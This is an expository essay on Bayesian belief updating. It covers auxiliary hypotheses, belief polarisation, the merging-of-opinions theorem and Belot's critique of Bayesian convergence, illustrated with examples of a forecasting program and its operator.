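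In another experiment that Gershman cites, Chance and colleagues gave some participants an intelligence test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. These participants scored higher than the others and wrongly predicted that they would do better on a later test. They should have accepted that the answer key had helped, but in Gershman's account, a strong belief in their own ability led them to reject that explanation. The results also fit a less charitable account, in which people take credit for success because they enjoy it.

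Gershman thinks Bayesian accounts are still testable, because researchers who measure a person's prior and likelihoods separately can calculate the one posterior that Bayes' rule allows. In studies that have done this, people typically used both the prior and the likelihoods but did not combine them exactly as the rule requires. He wrote that nobody had yet systematically studied how people blame auxiliary assumptions in this way.

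The same arithmetic can protect an unflattering belief. Someone might be 90% sure that they are incompetent and 60% sure that the person testing them is honest. If an honest tester would never praise an incompetent person, and praise is equally likely in every other case, they should still be 78% sure that they are incompetent after being praised. The psychologist Tobias Kube and colleagues use the term *cognitive immunisation* for such responses in depression, which include treating a success as an exception or doubting that the praise was sincere.

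Some evidence on depression does not fit that description. Immunisation would appear as too small a response to good news, but Korn and colleagues found that people with depression gave good and bad news about equal weight, whereas most people give more weight to the good. Gershman suggests that depressed people may see events as beyond their control, so they can neither take credit for good outcomes nor explain away bad ones. He also considers the simpler possibility that they start with a lower opinion of themselves.

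People also invent explanations when their self-image is not at stake. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated and extended an old study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The 119 participants read a psychologist's sketch of a student called Tom W., with a warning that it relied on tests of uncertain validity. The sketch described Tom as orderly, self-centred and short on sympathy. Participants guessed what he was studying, and then learned that he was training to teach disabled children.

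Only 8% of participants gave the obvious explanation, that the sketch was wrong. Another 75% kept the sketch and added an assumption, for example that Tom might have had a hard time growing up and wanted to help other children. In a second scenario, about social life, 47% added an assumption and 42% blamed the original report. In a third, about physical events, 35% added an assumption and 60% blamed the report. Across all three scenarios, 52% of answers added an assumption and 37% blamed the report.

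A follow-up study with 29 people made it easier to blame a source. Each participant read pairs of conflicting reports from named sources, some far more credible than others, and explained the conflict. They still invented an extra assumption in 27% of cases. The share was highest, at 38%, when a credible source contradicted an earlier report from a dubious one, even though that first report should be easiest to reject. But the 38% represents just 11 answers, and the researchers' statistical model showed no effect of credibility.

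These percentages count explanations and don't measure belief. The instructions in the first experiment asked for a theory that connected the sketch with the outcome, so participants had good reason to offer a story about Tom's childhood. Those who did may also have lost some faith in the sketch. Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that people revised more in the physical scenario because physical facts matter less to their sense of self. But Tom W. was a stranger, and his choice of career can hardly have threatened anyone's sense of self either.

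### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

Two people can see the same evidence and each become more certain of their own side without either being unreasonable. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this can happen. In one example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing White.

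If two people agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis, and the result depends on nothing else, then any result has the same Bayes factor for both and cannot move their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues examined eight ways of connecting one further factor to a hypothesis and a piece of data. Opposite updates are possible only if the factor can affect the data without going through the hypothesis, as the colour of the pieces does in the chess game. Three of the eight arrangements allow them. When the researchers chose the probabilities for those three at random, the two people's beliefs moved further apart in between 5% and 12% of trials.

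Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues assumed that each reader expected the expert consensus to be against them and researchers to lean towards that consensus. Such a reader has grounds to attribute the opposing study to bias. With the illustrative probabilities they chose, a supporter who starts at 80% should rise to about 88% after reading both studies, and an opponent who starts at 20% should fall to about 12%.

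They then tested whether people reason this way when the experimenter controls the background beliefs. 417 people diagnosed a patient who had one of four fictional diseases, which fell into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was among earlier patients with the same symptoms. Participants said which class was more likely and how sure they were, then saw two contradictory test results.

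In one condition, the first test result pointed to a common disease in the class participants favoured, and the second pointed to a very rare disease in the other class. The tests could not both be right, and the second was more likely to be wrong, so under Bayes' rule participants should have become *more* confident in the class they favoured. Among those also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% did, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results named only the two classes. Among those not asked, the most common response was to become less confident (40%). In another condition, participants should have become less confident under Bayes' rule, and 52% to 63% did, compared with 38% or 39% in the control condition. Participants changed their confidence in the right direction more often than chance would explain, but many still got it wrong.

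The experiment shows that opposite updates can be reasonable and that some people make them for good reasons. As Jern and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what the readers in 1979 were thinking. Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, finds their account of those readers hard to believe. The account requires people to think that most others disagree with them, and there is good evidence that people usually overestimate how many others share their opinions.

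### The psychological immune system

Mandelbaum thinks that people change their beliefs mainly to avoid discomfort. Evidence against a belief hurts, especially if the person identifies with the belief, and a psychological immune system reacts to the threat. The centre of Quine's web of belief holds the beliefs that people would give up last. Philosophers usually put logic and arithmetic there, but Mandelbaum puts "I am good, smart and competent" there. Most people, he suggests, would not much care if they heard that arithmetic fails in some possible world, but would argue if told that experts had found them deeply immoral.

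His main evidence is an experiment that Daniel Batson published in 1975. Participants read a fake news article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God and that they had stolen his body. The article added that radiocarbon dating had shown the letters to be real. Christians who didn't believe the article blamed the source, so their faith stayed the same. Christians who did believe it became more convinced that Jesus was the Son of God.

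A believer who accepts that the letters are genuine could still blame the source by supposing that the letter writers were lying. This might keep the belief from falling, but it cannot explain why the belief rose. Mandelbaum concludes that no choice of priors could make that rise Bayesian.

Jern and colleagues had already proposed priors that could make a believer more confident after reading the article. Suppose that someone with a Christian worldview expects the followers of the true Son of God to have their faith attacked, while someone with a secular worldview expects the opposite. The article is an example of such an attack. With their illustrative numbers, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. The model's weakness is that it treats the evidence as "somebody has challenged Christianity", when the participants who matter had accepted the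 far more specific claim that the letters were real. Mandelbaum rejects a similar suggestion from a reviewer for this reason.

The finding itself may be wrong. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, notes that only twelve believers and eight nonbelievers accepted the article, all from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey, and that nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. He also cites work by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who looked for this kind of backfiring on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none. Later studies reproduced the death-penalty result when participants reported afterwards how their opinions had changed, but not when researchers measured opinions before and after.

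Mandelbaum's other well-known example has held up less well. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small American group that expected the world to end in a flood on 21 December 1954. According to the book, the failure of the prophecy made the members more committed and led them to start seeking converts. In a 2025 re-examination based on newly unsealed archives, Thomas Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that afterwards its leader, Dorothy Martin, recanted and the group fell apart. The researchers had also interfered with the events they described, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority. Mandelbaum had called the evidence from such groups only suggestive, partly because nobody had measured what members believed about the particular date.

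The remaining findings are less dramatic. In experiments by Craig Anderson and colleagues, people formed a theory about whether risk-takers make better or worse firefighters, sometimes just by imagining a reason, and held on to it when shown contrary data. Their self-image seems unlikely to depend on such a belief. Mandelbaum explains these cases by saying that keeping a belief feels easier than changing it. Haydar objects that Mandelbaum's theory does not specify when the immune system should switch on, since people revise trivial beliefs all the time and sometimes revise political and religious ones too.

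Haydar proposes instead that the brain approximates Bayes' rule using a limited sample of remembered evidence, and that evidence used to form a belief comes to mind more easily than evidence that arrived later. Somebody could sincerely accept a news article and then not think of it when asked about their faith. This is plausible, but Haydar grants that psychologists know little about how the mind selects the sample. Until they know more, a defender can explain almost any stubborn belief by assuming a suitable sample, so Haydar's theory, like Mandelbaum's, has a protective belt.

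### Telling a fair rescue from an empty one

Since a coherent agent and a stubborn one can end up with the same belief, some researchers have studied how each reaches it. In *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating*, Kim, Park and Young consider someone who sees a trusted friend take money from a tip jar. The observer might suppose that the friend is making change for a dollar, or might decline to think about it. Both responses leave the friend's reputation intact, but only the first takes account of the evidence. They propose using brain scans to check whether the observer was thinking about the friend's intentions. They also suggest looking at the order of events, since someone who is rationalising will probably reach the verdict before finding the explanation.

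Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, argue that people who believe in a conspiracy can follow Bayes' rule when they give up minor assumptions to save the central one, much as scientists do. If these believers go wrong, the paper argues, it is because their beliefs never settle into a stable and well-confirmed whole over the long run. This seems right, but it can take years to find out, and an observer may want to judge an excuse as soon as it is made.

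A quicker way to judge an excuse is to check whether a later failure could still lower the program's confidence. Suppose the program has failed its first test, blamed the data and ended up 78% sure of its accuracy. Its operators offer a second test with figures copied straight from the electricity meters. If the program accepts with 90% confidence that these figures are clean, another failure will lower its belief in its accuracy to 26%. The excuse was fair in that case, because it gave the operators something to check and left the belief open to contrary evidence. If the program replies that the meters must be rigged as well, a second failure will not change its belief.

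Sometimes an outsider can test the excuse directly. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on particles given off under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's side could have kept claiming indefinitely that the other team's observers were unreliable. But James Chadwick tested those observers under conditions in which no particles could have reached the screen, and they reported just as many flashes.

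An added assumption can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Le Verrier's proposal of Vulcan was as reasonable as his proposal of Neptune, because both gave astronomers something to look for. The problem was that he kept believing in Vulcan until he died, even after searches had failed to confirm that it existed.

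## Must agents who see the same evidence come to agree?

Rutherford's and Pettersson's laboratories disagreed about what their screens showed until Chadwick tested the observers. Many Bayesians have hoped that disputes would end even without such a test, because enough shared evidence should outweigh the two sides' initial beliefs. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, quote three researchers who in 1963 gave this as one reason people call empirical research objective. A famous theorem supports the hope, but only for agents with compatible priors, and only for questions the evidence can settle.

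### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962. It concerns two agents, P and Q, who read the same endless record, such as the forecasting program's hits and misses. Each agent's prior assigns probabilities to claims about the record, including claims that no finite part of it could settle, such as "the long-run hit rate is 90%". Q's prior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P's, written Q ≪ P, if every event that has probability 0 for P also has probability 0 for Q. This means that P rules out nothing that Q considers possible.

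After n entries, x₁ to xₙ, the distance between the agents is their largest disagreement about any event E:

dₙ = sup |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|

The theorem is then short:

if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1

So Q assigns probability 1 to the event that the two agents' forecasts of the whole future converge. Statisticians call this convergence the merging of opinions. If P ≪ Q also holds, P assigns that event probability 1 too.

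Suppose the program (Q) is certain that it gets 90% of its forecasts right, while its operator (P) considers rates of 90% and 50% equally likely. Each correct forecast has a Bayes factor of 1.8 in favour of the 90% rate, and each wrong one has a factor of 0.2. After nine correct forecasts and one wrong one, the operator is 97.5% sure that the rate is 90%, and the largest difference between their probabilities has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 2.5.

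The proof tracks the ratio Zₙ, which is the probability Q gave to the record so far divided by the probability P gave to it. Zₙ starts at 1 and reaches 1.95 after the ten forecasts. P always expects the ratio's next value to equal its present one, for the same reason that a coherent agent's expected posterior equals its prior. A quantity that behaves like this and can't fall below zero must eventually settle. Absolute continuity ensures that Q also expects the ratio to settle at a finite value, Z, instead of growing for ever. In the example, the ratio can't exceed 2 because P gives half of its prior to Q's hypothesis.

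Once the ratio has nearly settled, the agents cannot disagree much about any future event, since finding out whether the event happened would move the ratio again. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives the exact relationship:

dₙ = E|Z − Zₙ| / 2Zₙ

Here E is P's expectation given the record so far. The numerator shrinks to zero and Zₙ approaches a positive number, so the distance shrinks to zero.

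### When one agent rules out what the other expects

If the operator is instead certain that the rate is 50%, no record will change either agent's mind, and they will always be 40 percentage points apart about the next forecast. Their distance over the whole future is 1, the largest possible, because the program gives a long-run rate of 90% probability 1 and the operator gives it probability 0.

Absolute continuity can also hold in only one direction. The program that is certain that its accuracy is 90% is certain that its beliefs will merge with the undecided operator's, but the operator gives merging a probability of only 50%. If the program gets five of its first ten forecasts right, the operator becomes 99.4% sure of the lower rate. The program's belief doesn't change, so their largest disagreement grows from 50 to 99.4 percentage points.

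Nielsen and Stewart prove that an agent can expect only these two outcomes. Any prior P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with weight δ, and a part that lies on events with probability 0 under Q, with weight 1 − δ. If the agents share evidence that eventually settles every question, P gives probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to the distance growing to 1. P gives probability 0 to the distance settling at an intermediate value such as 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever. For the undecided operator, δ is one half.

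This law implies that, under the assumptions of the 1962 theorem, an agent can be certain of merging only if absolute continuity holds. Kalai and Lehrer had already proved this converse in 1994. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) reaches the same result for a broader class of priors. If P gives every finite record some probability and merges with Q, then Q ≪ P. Absolute continuity is therefore essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient.

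Nielsen and Stewart argue that reasonable agents cannot always avoid ruling out what others consider possible. When the possibilities are as numerous as the points on a line, every prior must give probability 0 to some events that could happen. No single prior can serve as the standard for all the others, either. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how close two opinions are. It can hold between agents who put a claim at 99% and 1%, but it fails if one puts the claim at zero and the other at one in a million. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* treats failure to merge as the generic case and calls for restricting priors using evidence about how people behave.

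But some failures to merge are harmless. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects 11% of trials to succeed and an optimist who expects 89%, both with priors spread over every possible rate. The true rate is 65%. After 600 trials with 386 successes, the sceptic gives the next trial a 63.5% chance of success and the optimist gives it 64.7%. An observer who knew that the rate was exactly 65% would never merge with either of them in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, because a smoothly spread prior gives any exact rate probability 0. All three would still come to agree about the next trial, and even about the next thousand.

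The theorem also does not limit how long agreement takes. After 600 trials, the sceptic and the optimist nearly agree about the next trial, but they are still about 23 points apart on some finer questions, such as whether the long-run rate is above 64%. In a second simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 success rates from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 trials, the largest disagreement still averaged 30 points, and it shrank most slowly when the true rate was below 0.4%, which the optimist had thought extremely unlikely. Merging also need not be steady. In a small example with five possible outcomes, both agents expect the first observation to increase the distance between them, although the second reduces it to zero.

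### A breakthrough that is always still to come

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that probabilities add up over infinite lists. Under this assumption, if a breakthrough has probability 0 on each particular day, it has probability 0 of ever happening. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice require probabilities to add up only over finite lists. An agent can satisfy these axioms and still be 50% sure that a breakthrough will come one day, while giving every particular day probability 0.

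Pomatto and colleagues use such an agent to show how merging can fail even when absolute continuity holds. In a simplified version, a program is 50% confident that it will go on being right half the time forever, and 50% confident that a breakthrough will one day make it right every time, but it gives probability 0 to the breakthrough coming on any particular day. Its operator is sure that the breakthrough will never come. The program rules out nothing that the operator considers possible, and the two give every finite record the same probability, because both are sure that the breakthrough will not have happened by any given date. So no record can change the program's confidence, and after a million days of being right half the time, it still gives the breakthrough a 50% chance.

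They also show that an opinion avoids this problem, merging with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it, if and only if it is not an average of two different opinions that both agree with it on every finite record. The data support both components of such an average equally, so they can never shift weight from one to the other. Every prior that adds up over infinite lists meets this condition, and so do some priors that don't add up in this way.

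The merging property also matters for testing self-proclaimed experts. Suppose an expert must announce probabilities for the whole future in advance, and the tester wants a test that an honest, informed expert will probably pass. If the tester allows any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, an expert who knows nothing can randomize their announcement so that they will probably pass whatever happens. But if the tester allows only opinions with the merging property, Pomatto and colleagues show that there is a test that any such strategy will fail on at least one finite record.

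### Agreeing about every score

The merging theorem guarantees agreement only about events that the shared evidence will eventually settle, and most beliefs about oneself are not predictions of such events.

The remaining disagreement can be large. The program with the suspicious log was still 91% sure of its accuracy after reading about 30 hits in 100. Suppose an operator reads the same log with the same 90% trust in it, but starts with only 50% confidence in the program. The operator's prior was 5% for an accurate program with a corrupt log and 50% for a guessing program, so the operator ends up 9% sure that the program is accurate. Both now expect a third of all future entries to be hits, but they will remain 82 points apart about the program however much of the log they read.

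One might expect this disagreement to disappear if both agents were almost sure what the evidence meant. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that it need not. In the standard model, two agents both know how often a good program and a bad one pass each test, so an endless series of tests tells them which kind they have. Acemoglu and colleagues let the agents be slightly unsure of these rates. A long series of tests then reveals the program's long-run pass rate, and each agent must decide what that rate implies:

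final odds on "good" = prior odds × (density of that pass rate if good ÷ density if bad)

The density measures how strongly the agent expected pass rates close to the observed one. Although the series is endless, it provides only a single number, which the agents can interpret differently.

Suppose a program is 67% sure that it is good and its operator is 33% sure. The program expects a good program to pass 82% of tests and a bad one 18%. The operator expects 80% and 20%. For each pass rate, both are 99% sure that the true value is within half a percentage point of what they expect, and they spread the remaining 1% evenly over all possible rates. This 1% amounts to a small suspicion that the tests are uninformative.

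| Long-run pass rate | Program's belief that it is good | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 67% | under 0.1% |
| 18% | under 0.1% | 33% |

An 82% pass rate is what the program expected from a good program. To the operator, that rate fits neither a good program nor a bad one, so the operator concludes that the tests are uninformative and keeps the original 33%. Whatever the pass rate, they end up at least 33 points apart. Beforehand, each was 99% sure that it would learn the truth and almost as sure that the other would not.

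Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every standard model, arbitrarily small doubts can cause substantial and lasting disagreement, even when the agents expect the same rates.

This result shows that some small doubts have this effect, but not that most do. The example relies on opinions with sharp edges, so that 82% and 80% mean quite different things. If each agent's density falls away smoothly from the rate it expects, the outcome depends on how fast it falls. With a bell curve, 82% is far more probable for a program expected to score 80% than for one expected to score 20%. The operator therefore still learns that the program is good, and the disagreement vanishes as the doubts shrink.

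With a thick-tailed curve, some disagreement remains. Suppose both agents start at 50%, and the density falls with the square of the distance from the expected rate. If one expects good programs to pass 80% of tests and bad ones 20%, and the other expects 82% and 18%, they end up only about 0.1 percentage points apart. If one expects 60% and 40%, and the other 80% and 20%, they end up 20 points apart. Thick tails arise in ordinary cases, such as when someone assumes a bell curve but is unsure how wide it should be.

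Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, the agents' beliefs can stay close together for an arbitrarily long time before they separate. A short record gives only a rough idea of the pass rate, which the agents interpret in the same way. Agents who agree after a thousand tests therefore might not still agree after a billion.

Uncertainty about what evidence means can also make good results less convincing when there are too many of them. In an example from the paper, a university president deciding on a promotion has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal would impress the president and five would impress more, but two thousand would make the president doubt what they had heard about the journal. Similarly, an agent told that its tests are hard might learn less from a perfect record than from a good one.

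### Moving further apart

Shared evidence can also increase a disagreement, as the two spectators of the chess game showed. Nielsen and Stewart describe a coin toss after which two people who fully agreed come to disagree. A similar case can arise with a test. Suppose a light turns green or red to show whether the program has passed, and two engineers remember the colour code differently. One is 90% sure that green means a pass, and the other is 90% sure it means a failure. Both think the two colours are equally likely whatever the code is, so before the test both give a pass a probability of 50%. If the light turns green, the first engineer goes to 90% and the second to 10%. If it turns red, the first goes to 10% and the second to 90%. Both can tell before the test that they will end up 80 percentage points apart whichever colour appears.

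Two agents can move further apart on one question while moving closer overall. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two experts are at first 46% and 58% confident that a particular party will win an election, and later 33% and 67% confident. Over the same period, their largest disagreement about any event falls from 62.5 percentage points to 33.

In both cases, people polarise about one thing because they disagree about another. Economists had already shown that agents cannot polarise on a single scale, such as ability from poor to good, if they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Here, "polarise" means that one agent shifts probability downwards along the whole scale while the other shifts it upwards. Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull proved the result in 2007 for signals with monotone likelihood ratios, meaning that a better result always favours higher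 ability over lower. In 2013, Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff extended the proof to any signal, for scales with finitely many levels.

A scale of three levels (poor, fair and good) shows why. Evidence raises an agent's probability for a level exactly when it is more probable at that level than the agent expected overall. If the operator shifts downwards, the evidence must be at least as probable under "poor" as under "good". If the program shifts upwards, it must be at least as probable under "good" as under "poor". Both can be true only if the evidence is equally probable under the two levels and as probable as each agent expected overall. It must then be just as probable under "fair", so neither agent's probabilities change. The two agents' *average* estimates can still move apart, as they do in some examples Dixit and Weibull gave.

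Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, found that the impossibility disappears when agents have beliefs about several things at once. Two agents can then polarise on all of them and stay polarised even after endless evidence. To adapt the paper's simplest example, suppose a program forecasts both electricity demand and electricity prices. The program and its operator learn that both forecasts depend on the same weather model, so the program must be good at both or at neither, but they learn nothing about which.

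| Possibility | Operator before | Operator after | Program before | Program after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Good at demand only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Good at prices only | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Good at neither | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |

The news rules out the two middle rows, so each agent scales up the probabilities of the other two until they total 100%. The program's belief that it is good at forecasting demand rises from 62.5% to 75%, and the operator's falls from 37.5% to 25%. Their beliefs about whether it is good at forecasting prices change in the same way. Neither agent has made a mistake or received any evidence about the quality of the weather model.

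For beliefs about two things, Danenberg works out which evidence can have this lasting effect. Endless evidence eventually leaves a set of possibilities that it cannot tell apart, and each agent's final belief is its prior restricted to that set. Apart from some borderline cases, the agents can polarise on both scales exactly when the set meets three conditions:

- *Spanning:* the highest and lowest level of each ability appear both among the possibilities that remain and among those the evidence has eliminated.
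- *Balance:* the evidence does not point towards generally high or generally low ability.
- *Non-compensation:* the evidence does not systematically pair a high level of one ability with a low level of the other.

When each ability is either good or bad, only "good at both or neither" meets all three. Danenberg suggests that, similarly, learning that political positions on separate issues belong together could push people apart on each issue.

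Even then, the agents' beliefs cannot move in opposite directions on every combined claim. The program's belief that it is good at one or both kinds of forecast falls from 87.5% to 75%, and the operator's belief in the same claim also falls, from 62.5% to 25%. Danenberg proves that no single piece of evidence can make one Bayesian more optimistic, and another more pessimistic, about every claim that greater ability can make true but never false.

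### Which agent is dogmatic?

The distance between two agents' beliefs is the same measured from either side, so you can't tell from a lasting gap which agent has the dogmatic prior. When the program certain of 90% and the undecided operator move apart, only the program is dogmatic. When the program faces an operator certain of 50%, both are dogmatic, although one of them may be right. The program at 91% and the operator at 9% also disagree permanently about the same log, though neither has a dogmatic prior. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that lasting disagreement over shared evidence does not show that either side has reasoned badly.

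A different kind of evidence, such as the hand check, can distinguish these cases. The check lowered the program's confidence in its own accuracy from 91% to about 3%. It would lower the operator's confidence in the program from 9% to about 0.03%, so the two would almost agree. A program certain of its accuracy would remain at 100%.

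## Must a rational agent trust its own judgement?

A program that is certain of its accuracy has an unusual prior, and its designers could have given it a better one. But every standard Bayesian agent, whatever its prior, is certain that its opinions will converge to the truth. This certainty follows from the laws of probability, and philosophers disagree about whether it is harmless or a flaw in Bayesian theory.

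### The convergence theorem

Suppose an agent reads an endless record, such as the program's hits and misses, and wonders about a hypothesis H that the complete record would settle. Let Pₙ(H) be its probability for H after n entries. The theorem is then:

P(Pₙ(H) → 1 if H is true, and Pₙ(H) → 0 if H is false) = 1

Paul Lévy proved this in 1937, and Joseph Doob's more general theorem of 1953 includes it (Huttegger 2022, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*). The outer P is the agent's own prior, so the theorem describes only what the agent expects.

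The agent's probability for H must eventually settle, for the same reason that the ratio does in the proof of the merging theorem. The proof that it settles at 0 or 1 relies on the prior being *countably additive*, meaning that its probabilities add up over infinite lists. Under such a prior, finite records can approximate the infinite one. For any margin of error, say 1%, there is a rule for guessing from a long enough finite record whether H is true, and the agent gives that rule at most a 1% chance of being wrong. By the agent's own probabilities, its best guess from the same record is at least as good. Since this holds for any margin, however small, the agent's probability cannot settle between 0 and 1.

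Like the merging theorem, this one puts no limit on how long learning takes and covers only questions that the data would settle. The data would not settle whether the program with the suspicious log is accurate, so the theorem does not cover that question.

### Belot's charge of pride

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that this certainty is arrogant ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Belot's examples are questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a sequence of 0s and 1s will eventually become constant. The theorem requires an agent to be as certain of answering these correctly in the long run as it is of learning the bias of a coin.

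Belot constructs a prior for such questions by mixing a fair coin with a list of particular sequences. A version with rounder numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the program is estimating the probability that, from some day on, all its forecasts will be right. It gives 50% to guessing for ever, with an even chance of being right each day, and 50% to eventually becoming perfect. Assuming it becomes perfect, it gives probability 1/2 to never missing, 1/4 to a last miss on day 1, 1/8 to a last miss on day 2, and so on. Each forecast before the day of the last miss has an even chance of being right.

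If its latest miss was on day m, its odds on becoming perfect after n days are about 2ⁿ⁻²ᵐ to 1, so that each further hit roughly doubles them. The following record keeps changing its mind:

| Record | Belief that it will become perfect |
|---|---|
| Eight hits | 99.2% |
| A miss on day 9 | 0.3% |
| Sixteen more hits | 99.2% |
| A miss on day 26 | about 1 in 45 million |
| Thirty-three more hits | 99.2% |

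If the record continues in this way, the program never stops making misses, so it never becomes perfect. Yet its confidence that it will become perfect reaches 99.2% infinitely many times.

The program assigns probability 0 to a record that keeps misleading it like this. After a miss on day m, a guesser needs about m hits in a row to bring the program back to even odds, and the probability of such a run is about 1/2ᵐ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, such runs eventually stop with probability 1.

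Topologists measure the size of a set of records differently. Suppose two players take turns extending the record, each adding as many entries as they like. The first wants the endless record they produce to be one on which the program's opinion settles on the truth, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by adding hits on every turn until the program is more than 50% confident, and then adding a miss. A set is *meagre*, or negligible to a topologist, exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final record out of it. The records on which the program succeeds therefore form a meagre set, and its failures are *typical* even though it gives them probability 0.

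Belot proves the same for every "open-minded" prior. A prior is open-minded if, after any finite record, some further data would raise the agent's probability above 50% and other data would lower it below 50%. Every prior, including those that can settle permanently on an answer, fails on infinitely many records. An agent could adjust its prior to fix some of these failures, but it would then fail on other records. Belot thinks an agent who knows this could reasonably suspect that it might fail, and objects that Bayesian theory rules out this suspicion.

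In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot proves a parallel result about forecasts. A forecaster that announces a probability of snow every day is *high-low calibrated* if, in the long run, its average forecast matches the frequency of snow both on the days when it announced at least 50% and on the days when it announced less. An adversary who controlled the weather could prevent calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Belot uses this strategy to show that every forecaster, open-minded or not, fails on typical sequences. Philip Dawid had already proved that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Belot concedes that the result causes no special problem for working statisticians, since calibration over an infinite sequence has little to do with practical questions.

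The charge does not depend entirely on topology. Belot (2023), in *Edenic Orgulity*, restates it as a choice between two games in the Garden of Eden. A gardener used a fair toss to decide whether a coin's chance of heads would be a rational number, such as 2/3, or an irrational one, such as 1/√2, and then tossed that coin endlessly. In the first game, players guess the chance of heads, and in the second, they guess whether it is rational. They see the tosses one at a time and revise their guesses. They win some fruit if their guesses converge to the truth and suffer something very unpleasant otherwise.

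A player who always guesses the observed share of heads has no chance of losing the first game, whatever the coin. No strategy for the second game is as safe. A Bayesian whose prior gives some probability to every rational number is bound to win if the true number is rational, but has no chance of winning for a large set of irrational numbers. Belot thinks that a rational person may play the first game and refuse the second. A standard Bayesian who wants the fruit must play both, because such an agent assigns probability 1 to winning each.

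The gardener's procedure fixes some probabilities, and the agent's prior supplies the rest. A Bayesian treats both kinds alike when deciding what to do. Belot thinks an agent may reasonably give less weight to the probabilities that come from its prior. A committed Bayesian can answer that an agent afraid to play doesn't have the prior it claims to have.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is that topological size has nothing to do with rational belief. In 2018, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues examined a rule against giving probability 1 to any meagre set. Someone who thinks a coin is fair gives probability 1 to its landing heads half the time in the long run. But the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set, since the second player can always add enough heads to push the running share above 90%. So the rule would forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. A stricter rule, which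 requires probability 0 for every meagre set, would force people to be certain that the share of heads will swing between nearly 0 and nearly 100% forever.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never proposed such rules. On their reading, Belot asks only that agents be *permitted* to give a typical failure some probability. They compare this with Bruno de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti thought a rational person could consider the lottery fair, but countable additivity forbids it. The tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, but if they are all equal, they add up to either 0 or infinity. This answers Cisewski's objection, but Nielsen and Stewart concede that the charge still lacks an explanation of why confidence should ever follow topological size.

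Simon Huttegger's replies to Belot concern what the theorem claims. In 2015 he proposed treating two hypotheses as the same if no finite amount of evidence could distinguish them, relative to a background probability measure. Differences that appear only with infinite evidence then have no empirical meaning, and the failures Belot identified disappear. But the proposal relies on a probability measure to decide which differences are negligible, which is close to what Belot disputes.

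*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* takes the opposite approach and adds detail to the theory. It uses a version of probability theory with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, which can separate hypotheses that finite evidence approximates well from those it doesn't. For some hypotheses that seem beyond the reach of finite evidence, an agent can give a positive and not infinitely small probability to failing to converge to the truth. This approach keeps the ordinary rules of Bayesian reasoning and supports Belot's suspicion that the usual theorem treats very different questions too much alike.

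Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up countable additivity, which the convergence theorem needs. Without it, an agent can doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. One example is the program that is always awaiting a breakthrough, since it knows that it will stay at 50% forever.

Other agents of this kind do worse. Suppose a program is sure that its hit rate will change exactly once, either from 80% to a third or from a third to 80%. It gives each a probability of 50%, but gives probability 0 to the change coming by any particular day. So whatever it has seen, it believes the change is still ahead. If its hit rate falls from 80% to a third, the program becomes increasingly certain, as it sees more misses, that the rate started at a third and will rise to 80%. If the rate rises instead, it becomes increasingly certain that the rate will fall. The program can work out before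 its first forecast that it will end up certain of something false.

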